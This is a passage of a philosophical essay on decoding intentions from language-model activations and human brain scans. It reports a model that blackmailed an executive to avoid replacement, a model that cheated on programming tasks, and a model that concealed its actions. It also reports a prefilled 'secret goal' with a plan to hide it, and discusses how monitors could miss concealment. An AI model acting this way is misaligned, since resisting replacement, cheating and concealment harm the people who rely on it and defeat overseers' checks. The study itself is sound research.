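Ward and colleagues show that, with this addition, the 2018 definition can count an agent as intending a result it can't influence. Suppose an app recommends videos to keep people watching, and the best result for that goal is that a user falls asleep with the app running, which it can't influence. Under the definition, the app intends that result and not the ordinary watching that its recommendations produce. Ward and colleagues keep the inequality in the first condition but fix outcomes only in certain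 circumstances, and they require the set of circumstances to be as small as possible too. With these changes, an agent can intend only what it believes it can affect.

### Two reasons to run one simulation

Suppose the planner and the defender are each deciding whether to run the same simulation. Running it reduces utility by 1 unit and produces both a workable plan of attack and data on where a defence would work. The defender values the data at 10 and the plan at −2, because it would rather the plan didn't exist. The planner values the plan at 10 and has no use for the data.

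| | Run it | Don't run it | Don't run it, but get the data anyway | Don't run it, but get the plan anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 | 0 | 10 | −2 |
| Planner | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If nobody else supplies the defensive data or the attack plan, both the defender and the planner run it. If someone else supplies the data, the defender does better by not running it (10 against 7), but the planner still does better by running it (9 against 0). If someone supplies the plan instead, the planner no longer runs it but the defender still does. So the defender intends to get the data and the planner intends to get the plan, although they perform the same act and know that it produces both. For the defender, the plan is a foreseen side effect, as in Ward and colleagues' example, where a man burns down his own garage for the insurance and also destroys his neighbour's car.

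Another useful test is to offer the defender a safer simulation that produces the data but no plan. At the same cost, it would be worth 9 to the defender and −1 to the planner, so only the defender should switch. If a supposed defender kept choosing the dangerous version, that would be a reason to doubt that it is one.

Real cases could be more complicated. Someone who valued the data and the plan at 5 each would gain 9 from running the simulation, and would still run it if given either one alone. Only supplying both would make running it pointless, so this person intends to get both. If a tester supplied the plan, saw the simulation run anyway and concluded that the user was a defender, that would be a serious mistake.

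The planner might also need the defensive data to work out which defences to avoid. Under the definition, agents intend the steps towards their goals as well as the goals, so supplying the data could stop the planner too. The tester would then have to watch what each of them did with the data.

The result also depends on how the tester divides up the outcomes. If the causal model had a single variable for "the results of the simulation", supplying the results would stop both people, and they would seem to have the same intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model. They discuss a runaway trolley that someone diverts onto a loop of track, where it hits one man and stops, sparing five others. The person who diverted it intended only the hitting if the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, but intended the death if one variable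 covers both.

### Why one run isn't enough

Ward and colleagues also give a version of the definition for observers who don't know an agent's utilities. Researchers fix an outcome at the value the agent's behaviour would have produced, then see whether the agent behaves differently. Ward and colleagues apply this test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game where a player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it kept going to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin.

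The behaviour-based version is guaranteed to agree with the utility-based version only if the agent would make the best choice under every such change, and would change its behaviour only for a strictly better result. An agent may not meet these conditions if, as Bratman holds, intentions resist reconsideration. A planner already committed to running the simulation may keep going after someone has supplied the plan, and the test would then miss the planner's intention because it was firm.

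The agent also has to believe the guarantee. A planner who suspected the supplied plan was fake would still run the simulation, and one who recognised the test might stop in order to look like a defender. Researchers also need to know how the agent understands the situation. When Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4, one result was ambiguous because their change to the prompt could have altered either how the model understood the situation or its goals.

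On this view, researchers need more than a measurement to decode an attitude. They need interventions to find out what a state is for, counterfactual runs to find out what the system would do if the guards left, and a record of the system's history. The history matters because reading train timetables is part of an attack only if it grew out of an earlier plan to attack. Researchers also need it to tell whether an intention resisted reconsideration, since they have to know what chances there were to drop it.

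### Whether researchers could learn the physical basis once

Salt dissolves in water because of how its ions are arranged, so a chemist who recognises the arrangement can tell that a sample will dissolve without testing it. An intention's role must also depend on something physically present in the brain or the network. Researchers could therefore do the laborious tests once, on many cases, and use the results to label internal states. They could then train a probe on the labelled states and rely on it instead of repeating the tests.

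This is a good reply. Apart from randomness in word choice, a network's weights and current activations determine what it would do with any further input. A complete snapshot therefore leaves nothing out, though someone may have to run the network forward to find out what it implies. The planner and the defender could share an activation at one position in the text, but if they then responded differently to the same news, they must have differed elsewhere, perhaps earlier in the text. The functionalist argument works against reading only a small part of the system, or reading it without first learning what its states do.

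In some artificial agents, the basis is easy to find because a programmer put it there. Cariani describes a design that Bratman developed with David Israel and Martha Pollack, in which a planning agent keeps its beliefs, desires and intentions in separate stores. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss more recent agents that live in a simulated town and use a language model to plan their days. One agent's written description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the agent invited every resident. An observer could learn about that goal by reading the text file that contained the description. But the words worked as a goal only because the program passed them to the language model as one, and they would not have had that role in a file the program never opened.

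Nobody designed the internal states of an ordinary language model in this way, so researchers would have to find the link between basis and role by experiment, and it would have to hold in new cases. Results for belief are not encouraging. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) discusses probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained to tell whether a model represented a sentence as true. The probes did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but when Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences containing "not", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

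A probe for intention could fail in the same way, and firm, conditional and half-formed intentions might not have the same basis. Further training could also make a probe unreliable, because changing a network's later layers can give the same activation a different role. Researchers would need to repeat at least some of the demanding tests whenever the network changed.

The reply also assumes that there is a stable role to find. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations of the world, but that beliefs and desires also require robust dispositions to act. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but the overall evidence inconclusive. If a model pursued the release under one wording of a request and dropped it under another, there might be no intention for a probe to detect, even if every activation were recorded.

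## The view that attitudes are assigned by an interpreter, and whose they are

While functionalists look for a stable role behind each attitude, interpretationists hold that a person's attitudes are whichever ones make the best sense of that person's conduct as a whole. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defines interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it is rational and has them.

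The view grew out of work by two philosophers in the early 1970s. Donald Davidson (1973) imagined an interpreter among speakers of an unknown language. The interpreter can't work out what the speakers mean without knowing what they believe, or the reverse, and can only start by assuming that they are mostly right. Daniel Dennett described what he called the intentional stance, in which people predict a chess computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win and looking for the best move, rather than by tracing its circuits. For Dennett, if treating a system this way predicts its behaviour well, there is no further question about whether it really wants to win.

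*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) explains why Dennett still counted such attitudes as real. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, a "glider" is a shape that travels across the grid. A list of every cell at every moment is a complete description, but someone who spots the glider can predict what happens from a much shorter one. Dennett called patterns that allow this kind of shortcut "real patterns". The planner's intention would be one, because it explains months of purchases, lies and cancelled holidays that otherwise have little in common.

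Interpretationists don't think attitudes are made up. But if two interpretations make equally good sense of everything someone does, there may be no fact about which is correct.

### One act, two explanations

Suppose someone will pay up to £10 for a mask, and would certainly fall ill in an outbreak without it. The buyer might put the chance of an outbreak at 1% and think falling ill would be as bad as losing £1,000 today, or put the chance at 50% and think it would be only as bad as losing £20. Either way the mask is worth £10 to the buyer, because 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.5 × 20 = 10.

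A bet looks like a good way to decide between these explanations. A ticket that pays £100 if there is an outbreak should be worth £1 to someone who thinks the chance is 1%, and £50 to someone who thinks it is 50%. But if the buyer offers only £1, an interpreter can keep the 50% by adding that money would be worth much less to the buyer in an outbreak, when the shops are shut. (The numbers match exactly if it would be worth 99 times less than it would be without an outbreak.)

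For anyone who maximises expected utility, this trick always works. The expected utility of an act *a* is a sum over the possible situations *s*:

EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*a*, *s*)

Here *p*(*s*) is the probability of situation *s*, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of the result of choosing *a* in that situation. An interpreter can replace *p* with any other nonzero probabilities *q* and multiply each *u*(*a*, *s*) by *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*). Every term in the sum stays the same, so the new beliefs and desires predict the same choices as the old ones, however many choices the interpreter observes.

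Suppose a system has everything it needs for a release but stops before the last step. It may not want the release, or it may want it but believe someone is watching. Both explanations fit the refusal, but only the second implies that the system is planning.

### Whether a thought log would depend on who wrote it

A 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, turns this problem into an objection to Chalmers's thought log. It draws on Davidson and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine to argue that several incompatible sets of attitudes may fit an AI system equally well. There would then be no unique sequence of beliefs, desires and intentions to recover, and the log would depend on the interpreter's prior choices. One team might log "Goal: *p*" where another logged "Suppose: *p*", and neither would be mistaken. The abstract concludes that researchers must either reject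 interpretationism or defend constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

One could reasonably reject interpretationism. If minds have belief boxes, then what the mask buyer has stored there determines whether the buyer thinks the chance is 1% or 50%, even if no choice could reveal which.

Interpretationists can add constraints instead. One is that beliefs should follow the evidence, so a buyer who has seen no sign of an outbreak has no reason to put the chance at 50%. Another is that money should be worth about the same whatever happens. But constraints like these suit people better than language models, which can be inconsistent in ways that people rarely are. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It agreed in its reasoning, began its answer by calling the sum incorrect, and then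 apologised and called it correct. An interpreter who assumes that the model is consistent has to discount one of these statements.

Internal evidence is probably more useful. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that researchers have less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but have "perfect internal access" to the models. Researchers could search the system that stopped before the last step for an internal representation of being watched, remove it and run the system again. If the system then took that step, it would be hard to maintain that it had never wanted the release.

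Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that researchers with access to a model's internals must still choose how to interpret what they find. Probes of the Othello network gave very different results depending on whether researchers described the game in terms of black and white or of whose turn it was. A probe that seems to detect truth might instead be detecting what experts widely believe, since most training sentences would get the same label either way.

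Friedman and Duede also think probes are too coarse to distinguish belief from what Bratman calls acceptance, treating a claim as good enough to act on whether or not one believes it. For example, a defender who is building a model might accept that the attacker never makes mistakes. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances change with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede would therefore study a system's behaviour in many contexts, changing the evidence in some and the stakes in others.

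How much this matters depends on whether more evidence could break the tie. Finding out what the system does when it believes it is alone would break the tie between the two explanations of the refusal. If choices are the only evidence, nothing could break the tie between the two explanations of the mask, because they agree about everything the buyer would ever choose. Someone trying to prevent a release could accept a tie like that, since both interpretations would predict the same conduct, but it would be a much bigger problem for someone who wanted to punish a system for intending the release.

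### Whose intention is in a poisoner's monologue

Even when it is clear what the attitude is, it may be unclear whose it is. A language model that writes a convincing monologue for a poisoner has to represent what the poisoner wants and how they plan to get it. A decoder might correctly detect an intention to kill, but few people would conclude that the model intends to kill anyone.

The same goes for a human novelist, but an investigator can look for a novelist's own intentions in their life outside the novels. It is less obvious where to look for a language model's. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a model completes a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. They argue that writing this requires the model to represent the intentions of Linda, David and the story's implied author.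 The model need not have any of these intentions itself.

*Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three views of the characters, or personas, that a model presents. Realists think that the model has the persona's mental states. Simulationists think that it simulates the persona. Fictionalists think that the persona is a fictional character that the model generates, so the poisoner's intention is no more real than Hamlet's. The paper defends fictionalism even about a model's default assistant character. It argues that realists can't explain how training would produce the mental states, and that simulationism, taken literally, raises difficult conceptual questions. (For example, a simulated storm makes nothing wet, but a simulated calculation still gives the answer, and it isn't clear which of these a simulated intention is more like.)

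Fictionalists have to explain why this fiction is so useful. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) criticises a related view, on which people who talk to chatbots are playing a game of make-believe, for missing the difference between an advanced chatbot and a calculator. Keeling and Street draw a similar contrast using the film *Cast Away*, in which a stranded man befriends a volleyball he names Wilson. Attributing beliefs to a chatbot's character helps people predict the conversation, whereas attributing them to Wilson doesn't help anyone predict what the ball will do. Nobody could make the same predictions about the conversation by working through the model's computations. By Dennett's standard, that is enough for the character to have beliefs.

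This standard could easily produce too many minds. Keeling and Street describe two friends, Roberta and Callum, playing Dungeons and Dragons as the Ruthless Queen and Cadenza the Bard. An observer can predict that the queen will snap at the bard whenever he speaks out of turn. But Keeling and Street count two minds at the table, not four, because the players' own attitudes explain the game more simply and more reliably. For example, if the doorbell rings, Roberta will probably stop playing to answer it, which the queen's attitudes would not predict. Keeling and Street reject the equivalent explanation for conversations with language models, in which a model with a mind plays a character without one. They find it plausible that the character has a mind, which exists in the conversation and not inside the model.

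This case for realism is conditional on interpretationism, which they don't try to prove. It is much stronger for a character who talks with a user for weeks than for a poisoner who appears in one monologue, because the poisoner gives an interpreter so little conduct to explain.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also separates the owner of the attitudes from the model. He assigns the attitudes to a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory and calls them "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which leaves open whether they are genuine. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks no lasting character exists at all, partly because ten steps of one conversation might run in ten different data centres. If Chalmers or Keeling and Street are right, a decoder that reads one model's activations at one moment examines something that helps produce the owner of the intention,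 not the owner itself.

### When playing a role becomes having the attitudes

Someone who played the poisoner all day, every day, and acted on the poisoner's plans would be a poisoner. In *Mask or Mind?*, Berger and Dung discuss a version of this idea from Chalmers, who distinguishes role-playing a character from "realising" it, which means having its mental states. If a model never drops a character, an interpreter gains nothing by calling its behaviour role-play. But a model that stops being the poisoner when the user asks for a French translation is clearly only playing a role. Berger and Dung treat it as an open question how persistent a character must be before the model counts as realising it.

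They also explain why this is hard to test. A good role-player behaves like the character, and may have similar internal states too. If researchers find what looks like a belief, it could be the model's belief or the model's representation of a character's belief. Berger and Dung suggest checking whether the state changes when the character does. They cite a probe, built by the researcher Oscar Gilg, that seems to track how much a model likes a task. With the assistant character active, it responded strongly to doing maths and weakly to writing a phishing email. With an "evil" character active, it responded strongly to phishing. If the probe detects desires, they seem to belong to the character. (In a related study, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, ask whether role-play also changes a model's internal representations of truth.)

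If every candidate belief or desire changed with the character, that would support the view that the model has no attitudes of its own. A goal that stayed the same across characters would be a much better candidate for the model's own goal. Checking whether a goal persists in this way would be a useful test for a supposed planner, although a goal might also persist because several characters share it.

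### The assistant is a character too

According to what Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model, the assistant is a character, like the poisoner, rather than the model speaking for itself. A language model first learns to predict a huge body of text, and so learns to simulate the many kinds of people and machines that appear in it. Further training then refines one character, the Assistant, which users mostly interact with. Marks and colleagues think people can reasonably attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, even if they shouldn't attribute them to the underlying model.

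One of their examples shows how a decoded goal could mislead. Claude Opus 4 was asked what made it different from other assistants, and its private reasoning was started for it with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips" and a plan to hide this goal. A decoder might have found both the goal and the plan and attributed them to the Assistant. But making paperclips is a standard goal for dangerous AI systems in stories, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training would have given Claude this goal. The model probably just filled in a plausible secret for a character who was supposed to have one.

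Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's psychology explains everything the system does. The views they consider range from the model being like a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction that wears the Assistant as a mask and has alien goals of its own, to its being like an operating system that runs the characters and has no goals. They report evidence against both extremes. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it produced what looked like the rest of a computer file. An agent with steady goals of its own would probably not respond that way.

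On the other hand, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a *user's* message in which a coin toss would decide whether the user asked for a task that Claude likes or one that it strongly dislikes. In one version, the model wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions, the model before its further training typically gave the two results about equal probability. So the Assistant's preferences seem to affect text that isn't in the Assistant's voice, which we wouldn't expect if the model were only simulating the user.

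A system could also mislead people without any of its characters intending to. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice is never asked, so a decoder that checked each character for an intention to deceive would find none.

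### The same directions for everyone's emotions

Emotions differ somewhat from the attitudes discussed so far, but many can take a proposition, as when someone fears that *p*. Research on emotions also provides some of the best evidence on whether a model represents its own character's states differently from other people's. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To find a direction in the model's activations for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm", they averaged the activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions.

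These directions responded to an emotion whether it belonged to the user, a fictional character or the Assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues then looked for more specific directions, using dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant had different emotions. They found one set for the current speaker's emotions and another, almost unrelated, for the other party's. But each set was much the same whether the human or the assistant was speaking. The results were similar when the speakers were "Person 1" and "Person 2", and when the whole dialogue was a story told by the Assistant.

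A decoder built on these directions could therefore separate a speaker's fear from a listener's, but not the Assistant's fear from that of a character in its story. In the monologue, the poisoner is the speaker. If models represent intentions in the same way, which this study didn't test, a decoder would give the same reading for the poisoner's "I will do it tonight" as for the same sentence from an assistant that meant it.

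Sofroniew and colleagues can't rule out that they missed a separate representation for the Assistant. They tried to train a probe for emotions that a speaker has but isn't showing. In test dialogues, it identified deliberately hidden emotions 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing among the 15 options. But on ordinary documents, the passages it responded to most strongly had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training data. The original directions mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words.

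The represented emotions can still lead to harm. In one test, an early version of the model played a company's assistant and discovered that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without any intervention, it blackmailed him 22% of the time. Across the blackmail tests, strengthening the "desperate" direction made blackmail substantially more common, and strengthening "calm" made it rarer. So the direction that represents a fictional character's desperation can also change what the Assistant does. Sofroniew and colleagues call this a "functional emotion", and don't claim that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that even this label goes too far, because the directions change the model's output without reorganising its attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals.

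### Emotions or situations

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, questions whether the directions represent emotions. Desperate people in stories are usually also running out of options, so a direction extracted from those stories could represent either desperation or a lack of options. Peiris suggests that the model instead represents features of the situation, such as how constrained the agent is and whether anyone is monitoring it, and that the emotion directions pick up part of this because people describe such situations in emotional language.

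One of Sofroniew and colleagues' own results fits this reading. A user reports feeling great after taking a painkiller. When the researchers raised the dose from safe to life-threatening, the "terrified" direction became more active, although the user still sounded happy. They accept that this reflects the model's assessment of the situation and not the emotion the user expressed.

Some of Peiris's other evidence is weaker. Strengthening the "desperate" direction made the model cheat more on programming tasks without making it sound desperate. Peiris takes this as a sign that desperation wasn't the cause, but desperate people can stay composed. Peiris also points to Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which negative emotion directions made destructive actions less common, while desperation rose before the model cheated. An account based on situations would explain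 both findings, but so would the ordinary idea that different negative emotions have different effects.

Peiris proposes a good test. Anthropic's report also describes episodes in which the model hid what it had done, and gives results for features such as "concealment" but not for the emotion directions. If the emotion directions stayed flat while the concealment features were active, a monitor that relied on the emotion directions would miss some of the behaviour that matters most. The answer also matters for decoding intentions, because the planner and the defender are thinking about the same situation, and a direction that tracked situations would look the same in both.

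Whichever reading is right, finding an attitude in a model's activations is not enough to show that the model holds it. An entry in a thought log would need to record an owner as well as an attitude and a proposition, as in "the poisoner intends *p*", and researchers would also need to know whether that owner's attitudes control what the system does. They could test this by changing the represented intention. If it belongs only to the poisoner in the story, the change should affect the poisoner's next lines but not which files the system opens or which messages it sends.

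## What brain decoding has shown about human intentions

When someone in a brain scanner decides to subtract one number from another, the decision is clearly theirs. Volunteers can also show afterwards what they decided, which gives researchers the ground truth to score a decoder. Human experiments therefore avoid two of the problems that language models raise, so they are a good place to check whether anyone has decoded an intention at all.

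Most of these experiments use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, blocks about 3 millimetres across. Researchers train a classifier on patterns of signals across voxels, much as they train a probe on activations.

### A choice between adding and subtracting

In *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain* (2007), Haynes, Sakai and colleagues scanned eight people who privately chose, on each trial, whether to add or subtract two numbers. They held the choice in mind for 2.7 to 10.8 seconds before the numbers appeared. A screen then showed four possible answers, including the sum and the difference, and the answer they picked revealed their choice. The answers appeared in random positions, so participants couldn't prepare to press a particular button during the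 delay.

The researchers trained a classifier on seven of each person's eight scanning runs and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested it on every run. They did this separately for many small spheres of voxels. The best accuracy during the delay was 71%, compared with 50% for guessing, and came from the medial prefrontal cortex. Once people started the arithmetic, accuracy in that region fell to chance, and a region further back became informative instead.

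The 71% accuracy comes from the best of many brain locations, and picking the best tends to overstate accuracy. For each run of 32 trials, the researchers also reduced a person's brain activity during the delay to one pattern for adding and one for subtracting, so the classifier used patterns that each drew on about 16 decisions rather than single choices. The Max Planck Society's *Revealing secret intentions in the brain* announced that researchers could recognise intentions with 70% accuracy, which a reader could easily take to mean that they decoded each intention separately. Haynes was more cautious in Live Science's *Scientists Can Know Your Intentions*, saying that the work could not lead to a general mind-reading device because researchers must first observe people thinking particular kinds of thoughts.

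A bigger question is whether the classifier detected an intention or just a task rule that people were keeping in mind. Everyone intended to do one calculation or the other, so the experiment didn't test whether the classifier could distinguish intending to subtract from remembering, imagining or expecting a subtraction. The classifier's task was like telling apart two planners in the running case who have chosen different targets. A volunteer who was only memorising the word "subtract" might have produced the same pattern, but the experiment included no such volunteers.

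The word "intention" fits the experiment in some respects. Nothing made one sum more attractive than the other, so the volunteers' earlier beliefs and desires would not have settled the choice. But the researchers learned each choice only from the answer. If someone switched from adding to subtracting during the delay, the researchers would have recorded subtracting throughout. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether a choice resisted reconsideration, as Bratman expects an intention to.

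In related experiments, people freely chose when to press a button and whether to use their left or right hand. *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (Bode, He and colleagues, 2011) followed up earlier work that decoded the outcome of free decisions several seconds before people were aware of deciding. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes this as the brain having already "decided". The decoder may instead have picked up a leaning that made one choice more likely. If so, it predicted a commitment without detecting one, and a monitor built on it could flag people for plans they had not yet made.

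### When the setting changes

A detector for planners would have to work in settings its designers hadn't seen. Uithol, Görgen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions*, using 26 people and two simple actions, opening a container and putting it down. Volunteers saw a photograph of a breakfast or supermarket scene, with a sentence that gave them a reason for one of the actions. For example, if they had poured some milk and put the lid back on, it made sense to put the container down. After six seconds of blank screen, they pressed a button to show their choice.

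The researchers trained classifiers on one combination of reason and setting, using four of the five scanning runs, and tested them on the fifth. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Brain region | Same reason, same setting | Same reason, new setting | New reason, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parietal | 56.0% | 51.9% | 53.2% |
| Premotor | 56.2% | 51.6% | 51.4% |
| Prefrontal | 56.2% | 51.8% | 52.3% |
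| Cerebellum | 54.3% | 49.8% | 50.1% |

In the original setting, accuracy was low but reliably above chance in all four regions. It was still above chance when only the reason changed. When the setting changed, no region passed the researchers' threshold for a reliable result, although the parietal figure in the last column came very close. (This is odd, because changing both the reason and the setting ought to be harder than changing the setting alone.)

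Uithol and colleagues offer two explanations. The brain may have a common pattern for "open" that fMRI missed, perhaps because it combines with the setting in a complicated way. Or the brain may have no common pattern and form each intention out of processes tailored to the situation. The results don't settle which is right. In the direct tests with a new setting, the data were at best about three times as likely if there was no information to find as if there was some, and the parietal data in the last column were more likely if there was some. The drop in accuracy is better established, at least in three of the four regions, and matters most for building a detector.

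A classifier that recognises "open" whatever the reason would be useful for controlling a robot arm. But the planner and the defender may run the same simulation for different reasons, and a detector that ignored reasons could not tell them apart. A separate classifier might be able to decode the reason, but this experiment tested only whether the pattern for the action persisted when the reason changed.

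Uithol and colleagues, who included Haynes, could not decode anything from the medial prefrontal cortex, where Haynes and colleagues had their best result. They suggest this may be because their volunteers never carried out the actions. The volunteers only imagined being at breakfast or in a supermarket and pressed a button to say what they would do. In that respect they were more like the novelist than the planner, and it isn't clear that they intended to open anything.

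### Preparing a movement and imagining one

Imagined movements allow a more direct comparison between attitudes, because people can prepare, perform or just imagine the same movement. In *Motor imagery of hand actions* (2015), Pilgramm, de Haas and colleagues asked 20 people to close their eyes and imagine aiming with a finger, squeezing a bellows, or bending and straightening their fingers. In the brain regions where decoding succeeded, a classifier's accuracy at identifying the imagined action was 5 to 9 percentage points above the one in three expected from guessing. Forearm recordings showed no more muscle activity than at rest. The researchers note that their decoding accuracy was comparable to earlier results for intended or performed actions.

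*Decoding Intention at Sensorimotor Timescales* (Salvaris and Haggard, 2014) tested whether one decoder could distinguish left from right when people made a movement, imagined it or prepared to make it. The researchers trained the decoder on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, while people tapped a finger or imagined tapping it. They then tested it while the same people waited for a signal to press a button with a hand they had already prepared.

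They scored the decoder by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that it gives a random right-hand trial a higher "right" score than a random left-hand trial. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For prepared movements, the decoder scored 0.83, compared with 0.76 for a decoder trained only on prepared movements. The analysis included 12 people, after the researchers excluded eight others because of poor recordings or weak signals.

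Performing, imagining and preparing a movement have a lot in common, which is very helpful for controlling a device by thought but a problem for telling which of the three a person is doing. The decoder worked on prepared movements because it had learned something they share with imagined ones, and what they share can't show which attitude is present. This fits the accounts of pretence given by Leslie and by Nichols and Stich, in which the mind uses one code for content across different attitudes.

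Six of the volunteers also did trials in which they could choose freely whether to follow an arrow or use the other hand. The decoder scored 0.75 on free choices and 0.82 on instructed ones. Salvaris and Haggard suggest that people hold free choices more weakly because they might still change their minds. If that's right, the decoder was picking up something about commitment as well as content. But six people is a very small sample, their reaction times gave no clear sign that they were less prepared on free trials, and a weaker signal can have many causes besides a weaker intention.

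Ruiz, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Motor Intentions Decoded from fMRI Signals*, came closer to comparing two attitudes. Ten people saw an arrow showing which hand they would soon imagine using to reach for a tool and lift it, then waited for another cue before imagining the movement. During the wait, a classifier identified the hand with 63% accuracy in the posterior parietal cortex and 62% in the premotor cortex, where chance was 50%. Accuracy in these regions was between 80% and 91% once they were imagining the movement.

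In the same two regions, a classifier could distinguish waiting from imagining 83% to 86% of the time. It may have detected the difference in attitude, but it could also have used differences in timing, duration or what was on the screen. The waiting always came first, lasted 1.5 seconds and had an arrow on the screen, while the imagining always came later and lasted three times as long. The evidence would be more convincing if people intended and imagined at the same point in a trial, while looking at the same screen.

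The volunteers intended *to imagine* something. The novelist does too, since writing the chapter means deciding to imagine the release. So even a perfect detector of intentions would respond to the novelist, unless it could also show what the person intended to do.

### How people distinguish imagined things from seen ones

People rarely confuse what they imagine with what they see, so the brain must have some way to tell the two apart, and perhaps a decoder could use it. *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (Dijkstra and Fleming, 2023) tested how the brain does this. In the online experiment, 272 people were asked to imagine a striped pattern while looking at flickering visual noise. On the last trial, a faint real pattern gradually appeared without warning, and participants were then asked whether the pattern had been real or imagined. Each person could have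 only one such trial, because anyone who knew that real patterns might appear would start looking for them.

When a real pattern matched the one people were imagining, 41% called it real, compared with 25% when its stripes ran at right angles to the imagined ones. If the brain discounted whatever it was trying to imagine, people should have been worse at noticing the matching pattern. People who called a matching pattern real also said their imagery had been more vivid. In a second experiment, 339 people were shown no real pattern, and those who wrongly thought there had been one again reported more vivid imagery.

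Dijkstra and Fleming explain this with a simple model. The brain adds the imagined signal *i* to the signal from the eyes *e*, and people judge that something is real if the total passes a threshold *c*:

*i* + *e* > *c*

Imagined things usually seem imagined because *i* is usually weak. But the total doesn't show how much came from each source, so if *i* is strong enough, an imagined thing will seem real. A decoder that read only this total would make the same mistakes as the person. Asking people how sure they are doesn't solve the problem either (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024, *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*).

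The researchers also reanalysed brain scans of 35 people. A classifier trained to distinguish vivid from faint experiences in imagination also worked for seeing, and vice versa, with average accuracies of 52% to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weak evidence that imagination and seeing share a measure of strength.

In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) explain why the brain might take this risk. Someone who imagines turning a couch to see whether it will fit through a door needs to use what they have learned through perception about how objects move. A copy of the couch's image wouldn't be enough, just as a photograph of a video game can't show what happens next. Using the perceptual system itself is efficient, but the brain then has to keep track of which scenes are real.

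Two signs might help distinguish imagining something from perceiving it, but neither is decisive. Imagined scenes are usually less detailed, but some tasks require imagining in detail. People usually control what they imagine, but some images come to mind involuntarily, and people also use control to attend to real things. So the brain probably weighs several clues, and a decoder might have to do the same.

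These experiments concern the difference between seeing and imagining, which isn't quite the same as the difference between believing and imagining. A novelist could picture the release so vividly that it looked real and still know that it wasn't. But the experiments do weaken the idea that every imagined thing comes with an obvious label that a decoder could read.

### Accepting and rejecting a statement

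Identifying the sceptic would require detecting that they reject a claim. In *Functional Neuroimaging of Belief, Disbelief, and Uncertainty*, Harris, Sheth and Cohen (2008) scanned 14 adults as they judged written statements to be true, false or undecidable. The statements ranged from mathematics and geography to ethics and religion, so any difference in brain activity between the three judgements was unlikely to come from a single topic. The judgements were associated with different activity in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, among other areas. The researchers suggested that accepting and rejecting a statement depend partly on regions involved in pleasure and displeasure.

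This is a good design for decoding attitudes because it varies the content widely while comparing the same few attitudes. But the study compared average activity and did not classify individual judgements, so it has no accuracy to compare with chance. A difference in activity between "true" and "false" judgements also does not show that rejection is a separate attitude. On Frege's view, rejecting "seven is even" is the same as accepting "seven is not even". To test that, researchers would need to compare people's brain activity when they reject the first sentence with their activity when they accept the second.

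Choi and Kim (2019), in *Covert Intention to Answer “Yes” or “No” Can Be Decoded*, recorded EEG while people silently answered questions about themselves, and classified individual answers as "yes" or "no" with about 86% accuracy. Chance would be 50% if both answers were equally common. The decoder was trained to identify the answer people meant to give, which may differ from what they believe, because people can silently answer "no" when they know that the answer is yes.

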